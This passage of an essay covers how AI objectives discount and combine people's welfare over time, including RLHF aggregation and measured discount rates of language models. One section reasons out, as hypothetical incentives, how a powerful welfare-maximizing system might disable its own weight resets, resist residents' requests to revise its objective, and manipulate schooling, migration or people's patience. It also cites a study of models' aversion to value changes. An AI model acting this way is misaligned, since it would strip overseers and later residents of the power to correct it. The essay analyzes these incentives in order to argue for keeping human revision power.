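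Fading also limits the range of values the agent has to track. If nobody can receive more than one unit per step, a record with a factor of 0.9 never exceeds 10, while a full record can reach 1,000 after 1,000 steps. In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, agents learned fair policies with fading records but failed to learn them with full records as the time horizon grew. The factor of 0.9 discounts past benefits and does not determine how much future benefits should count. A designer who wants to serve people with different discount factors still has to choose weights for them and decide when, if ever, to reset those weights.

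## A powerful system given a population's welfare as its objective

An agent that runs a hotel affects few people, and its owners can replace it. Suppose instead that a town, or a much larger population, gives an AI system broad control over its investments and instructs it to maximize the population's welfare. That instruction leaves open four questions that determine how much the system will do for later generations:

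- Who belongs to the population, and does it include people who don't exist yet?
- Whose discounting counts: everyone's, the median resident's, an expert's or nobody's?
- How does the system put different people's utilities on one scale?
- Does it keep its first set of weights or reset them as time passes?

If a project costs every resident one unit of welfare now and benefits every resident in year 100, the smallest benefit that justifies the cost is one divided by the collective discount weight at year 100.

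| Objective | Weight at year 100 | Smallest benefit that justifies one unit now |
|---|---|---|
| Constant factor of 0.995 | 0.606 | 1.7 |
| Equal-weight sum, plus a third resident with a factor of 0.999 | 0.426 | 2.3 |
| Equal-weight sum of Ann and Ben, with weights set 50 years ago and never reset | 0.325 | 3.1 |
| Equal-weight sum of Ann and Ben, with weights set today | 0.186 | 5.4 |
| Equal-weight sum, plus a third resident with a factor of 0.5 | 0.124 | 8.1 |
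| Scaled sum of Ann and Ben | 0.066 | 15.2 |
| Mean factor of 0.97 | 0.048 | 21.0 |

A designer could describe any of these objectives as maximizing the town's welfare, but a project that returns ten units passes under five of them and fails under the other two. The thresholds differ more for later benefits. For a benefit in year 500, the threshold is about 12 units at a constant factor of 0.995, 300 under the equal-weight sum of Ann and Ben, 900 under the scaled sum, and 4 million at the mean factor.

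Counting people rather than generations changes the threshold again. Suppose the town grows by 1% a year and the system weights every resident equally before discounting. With a discount factor of 0.995, the sacrifice is justified if each later resident gains only 0.6 units, because there will be 2.7 times as many residents then.

A town council faces the same questions, but it usually decides one project at a time, and voters can object. A system with broad authority would apply one answer to every project at once. It might also be able to change the conditions in which it later pursues its objective. The incentives described below are inferences from the arithmetic of such objectives, not observations of AI systems.

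### Binding later decisions

Suppose the system adds Ann's and Ben's utilities and resets their weights to equal at every decision. A project would take one unit from each resident in year 50 and give each resident 2.5 units in year 100. The project is worth 2.5 × 0.186 − 0.341 by today's weights, a gain of 0.12 units per resident. After the reset in year 50, it is worth 2.5 × 0.341 − 1, a loss of 0.15 units, so the system will cancel it. The same conflict arises for any benefit between 1.8 and 2.9 units.

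If the system can foresee the reset, it has a reason to prevent the cancellation. Under today's weights, it should accept a loss of up to 0.12 units per resident to do so. It could sign contracts with heavy penalties, hand the project to a second system with fixed weights, or disable its own resets.

Another way to save the project is to change who will be counted in year 50. The project would pass in that year if people who discount like Ann made up at least 62% of the population instead of half. A system that influenced schooling, migration or family policy could try to raise their share. The residents of year 50 would appear to choose freely, although the system had selected the majority.

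### Keeping the founders' weights

A system that never resets its weights makes consistent decisions over time, but those decisions may conflict with what the people it serves want. In the earlier example of a project that gives up one unit in year 100 to gain two in year 150, the founders' weights favor the project, but the residents of year 100 would cancel it. If those residents asked the system to adopt equal weights, it would calculate that agreeing loses 0.19 units per resident, so it would have a reason to resist even if every resident supported the request.

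Pitis gives a version in which people's tastes change. At first the agent serves two wishes, one to work and one to play right away. Over the first ten steps, the wish to play right away changes into a taste for playing once every ten steps. A fully consistent agent plays once and then works forever, so the new taste never affects what it does.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) provides some indirect evidence about how language models treat changes to their own values. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues inferred models' preferences from many forced choices between outcomes, including outcomes in which the model's own preference between two things would later be reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. Choosing between described outcomes is also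 very different from obstructing an engineer, and the study did not test reversals of time preference.

### Changing people's patience

A system could also raise its score by changing how people discount, if the objective evaluates each outcome with the discount factors people would have in that outcome.

Suppose everyone in the town has one unit of welfare a year forever. Persuading Ben to discount like Ann raises the value of his stream from 20 to 100 in the unscaled sum, even though nobody's welfare changes in any year.

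Scaling removes this gain but creates a different problem if a loss lies ahead. On the scaled valuation, the flood in year 100 is a loss of 0.037 for Ann and 0.003 for Ben. If Ann came to discount like Ben, the combined loss would fall from 0.040 to 0.006, even though the flood would do just as much damage. Maximizing the scaled sum would therefore favor a cheap campaign to make Ann care less about the future, while ruling out the barrier, whose cost is 0.060 on the same scale.

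The system could also gain by changing who exists. If it adds up everybody's welfare, it gains from any additional life with positive welfare. If it averages welfare instead, it gains from preventing lives that would lower the average.

The theorems of welfare economics don't address these incentives, because they take people's discount factors as given. A designer could do the same by recording everyone's factors on one date and using only those. The flood would then still count in full under Ann's recorded factor, so the campaign would achieve nothing. But a fixed record also excludes changes that people make for good reasons, and it gives the founding population lasting control. The designer might instead ignore only the changes that the system causes, but this rule is hard to apply, because a system that runs schools or sets interest rates affects people's patience even when it isn't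 designed to.

### Revision, limited authority and a voice for later people

One response is to make the objective revisable. In Pitis's example of changing tastes, the influence of old preferences can fade at a chosen speed. The table shows how much the first period loses at different speeds, measured by its own preferences.

| Setting | What the agent does | Value to the first period |
|---|---|---|
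| 1.00 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every ten steps | 3.198 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every ten steps | 3.105 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then plays every ten steps | 2.932 |

At a setting of 0.90, the first period keeps 97% of the best possible value and later tastes still take effect. The founders lose little because they discount the later steps heavily. An agent therefore has only a small incentive to resist revision, but it would still choose 1.00 if it could choose the setting at the start. People therefore have to keep the power to revise, and the agent must not be able to remove it.

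Limits on authority work more directly. A system that can only recommend projects, or that needs fresh approval every ten years, has fewer ways to bind or entrench anything. The disadvantage falls on people who will live later. In the year-50 example, residents who discount like Ann and Ben would cancel the project, and the residents of year 100 would lose 2.5 units each. A ban on irreversible commitments protects people in year 50 from the founders but wouldn't prevent this cancellation.

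Separate representation addresses that problem by giving later people influence that doesn't depend on how much the living care about them. Adding a direct weight of 0.1 for the residents of year 100 to the equal-weight sum lowers the threshold from 5.4 units to 3.5. Feng and Ke's approach, which counts every generation, can support a constant factor of 0.995, with later generations supplying the remaining 0.42 of the weight at year 100. A town could also represent later residents outside the objective, by appointing a body that can veto or delay projects on their behalf. In both cases, living people choose the weight or appoint the body, and nobody can ask the later residents whether the result serves them.

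Current AI systems don't receive an explicit welfare function of this kind. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of their answers, and those people may never mention discounting. This makes the incentives above less immediate, but the problem of aggregation remains because the training still has to combine the judgements somehow.

### How training on ratings combines people

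In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a developer fits a reward model to these comparisons that gives each answer a single score. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual method assumes all the comparisons come from one person who has one set of utilities and sometimes makes mistakes.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examine what happens when the comparisons depend on hidden context, which is anything the reward model can't observe, such as a rater's identity. They prove that the standard method then ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer wins against the others. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not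 to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, although the information would help the minority far more than it would inconvenience the majority.

A rater's discount factor can be hidden context too. Suppose 60% of raters discount like Ben and 40% like Ann, and each rater always prefers the answer he or she values more. A user asks whether the town should build the flood barrier. On average, the raters value building at +0.50 units, so building wins under a weighted sum. But if the only answers are "build" and "don't build", "don't build" wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. Building wins under the sum if at least 26% of the raters discount like Ann, but it wins under the comparisons only if more than half do.

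The result changes if the trainers add a third answer recommending a barrier that costs twice as much and protects the town equally well.

| Answer | Ann's valuation | Ben's valuation | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the ordinary barrier | +2.66 | −0.94 | 70% |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Build the wasteful barrier | +1.66 | −1.94 | 20% |

The ordinary barrier now has the highest score, because every rater prefers it to the wasteful one. No rater's view of the future has changed, so the weight given to people living in year 100 depends partly on which other answers the trainers happened to include.

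Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under a Borda count. If the raters who discount like Ben falsely claimed to prefer the wasteful barrier to the ordinary one, the ordinary barrier's average would fall to 40%, and "don't build" would win again.

The same paper proves that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited samples. The standard method does recover it under certain conditions, chiefly that people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer. Differences in discounting are unlikely to meet that condition. Ann and Ben differ by 0.04 on the value of a unit next year and by 0.36 on a unit in year 100, so they disagree much more over answers about the far future.

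A reward model can at least detect such disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Some raters in their dataset had judged how helpful the answers were, and others how harmless. In one version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated utility for the helpfulness ratings alone and 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone, but only 53% for the two combined. Choosing answers by the low end of the range also made some reward models less likely to favor harmful answers. In disputes about the future, though, this caution would resemble that of the pessimistic planner, who favored the status quo in the barrier example.

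### How much average welfare the training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss from combining ratings in this way. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility the method's policy achieves. A distortion of 2 means users might get only half the achievable average.

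The model assumes that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that users are more likely to choose the better of two answers when the difference in utility is larger. The parameter β measures how reliably they do so. At β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each user supplies only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least 2.5 at this β, because the comparisons contain too little information about how strongly people feel.

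For large β, this unavoidable distortion is about β/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, achieves this level. RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as large. It can grow exponentially with β when the developer requires the trained model to stay close to the original one, and with some ways of choosing the pairs, it has no limit that depends on β alone. Gölz and colleagues describe the standard reward model as serving a "mythical" user whose utilities best explain everybody's comparisons.

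This model doesn't attach dates to benefits. Its benchmark is the average utility of the users, and every rater is alive now, so even a method with no distortion would give later people only the weight that present users give them. If half the raters discount like Ann and half like Ben, a perfect average of their utilities, on the unscaled measure, gives the same threshold of 5.4 units as before. Better aggregation can protect a patient minority among the raters, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for groups. But future people supply no ratings, so they need some other form of representation.

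Mazeika and colleagues tried a more explicit way of giving a model a population's preferences. They used US census data to create profiles of citizens, had a language model simulate an assembly of those citizens, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Developers can thus specify the population whose preferences a model learns. Here the population was simulated present-day Americans, so the percentages measure agreement with them, not with real citizens or later generations.

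### How patient language models are

A language model may choose as if it had a discount rate even without instructions about discounting. *Utility Engineering* tested this by having models choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers found the sum at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolas also fitted better in more capable models, after the researchers excluded models with inconsistent answers.

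The study concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future. But the shape of a discount curve doesn't show how heavily the future is discounted overall. Models also learn from text by many people, so the shape may come from averaging across people who each discount at a different constant rate, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

*EconEvals* (2025) gives rates that are easier to compare. It asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. The overall rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some models' choices implied higher annual rates over short delays, but others' did not.

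| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

*EconEvals* suggests that a model's high discount rate over one month may reflect the trouble of collecting a later payment rather than present bias. Someone with a steady rate of 5% who wants an extra dollar for that trouble would seem to have a rate of about 17% over one month but only 5.2% over five years. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month, citing in part the effort of keeping track of a future payment.

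The rates were fairly stable when the researchers added one of 36 names for the user. The names had no significant effect, and differences between the six models tested explained 97.9% of the variation in rates. This doesn't show that the rates carry over to other kinds of decision. A model that picks $100 now for a user may be allowing for what the money could earn in a bank, which wouldn't show how it would value the welfare of people in the next century. If the rates were extended to year 100, each unit given up now would have to produce a benefit of more than 40 units at the lowest rate and tens of thousands at the highest.

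Smaller models are less consistent. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard 27-choice questionnaire and found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of human controls. Reasoning step by step increased present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters but made one with 8 billion unusually patient. They also gave the smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 960 investment questions that offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the user needed the money within one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, yet the model picked the later sum about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly in at least 95% of cases.

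*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise reports that most of the models it tested, including several trained to reason at length, didn't become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose relative to the delay. It makes little sense to assign a discount rate to a model whose choices show no such pattern.

Even consistent answers may imitate human ones. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller sums sooner, and explained that it had recognized a standard psychology experiment and estimated where a typical impatient person would switch. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached an answer. But if this account is right, the test measured the model's knowledge of human impatience, and the model might discount quite differently when managing a real fund.

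Developers can also change a model's apparent patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the Qwen model's internal activations, which multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, although stronger versions made its writing worse. For more capable models, an instruction may be enough. When *EconEvals* specified an interest rate between 1% and 20% in the prompt, 15 models made the choice consistent with that rate in 94% to 100% of cases. With annual compounding over a century, each dollar must return $2.70 at a rate of 1% and about $83 million at 20%.
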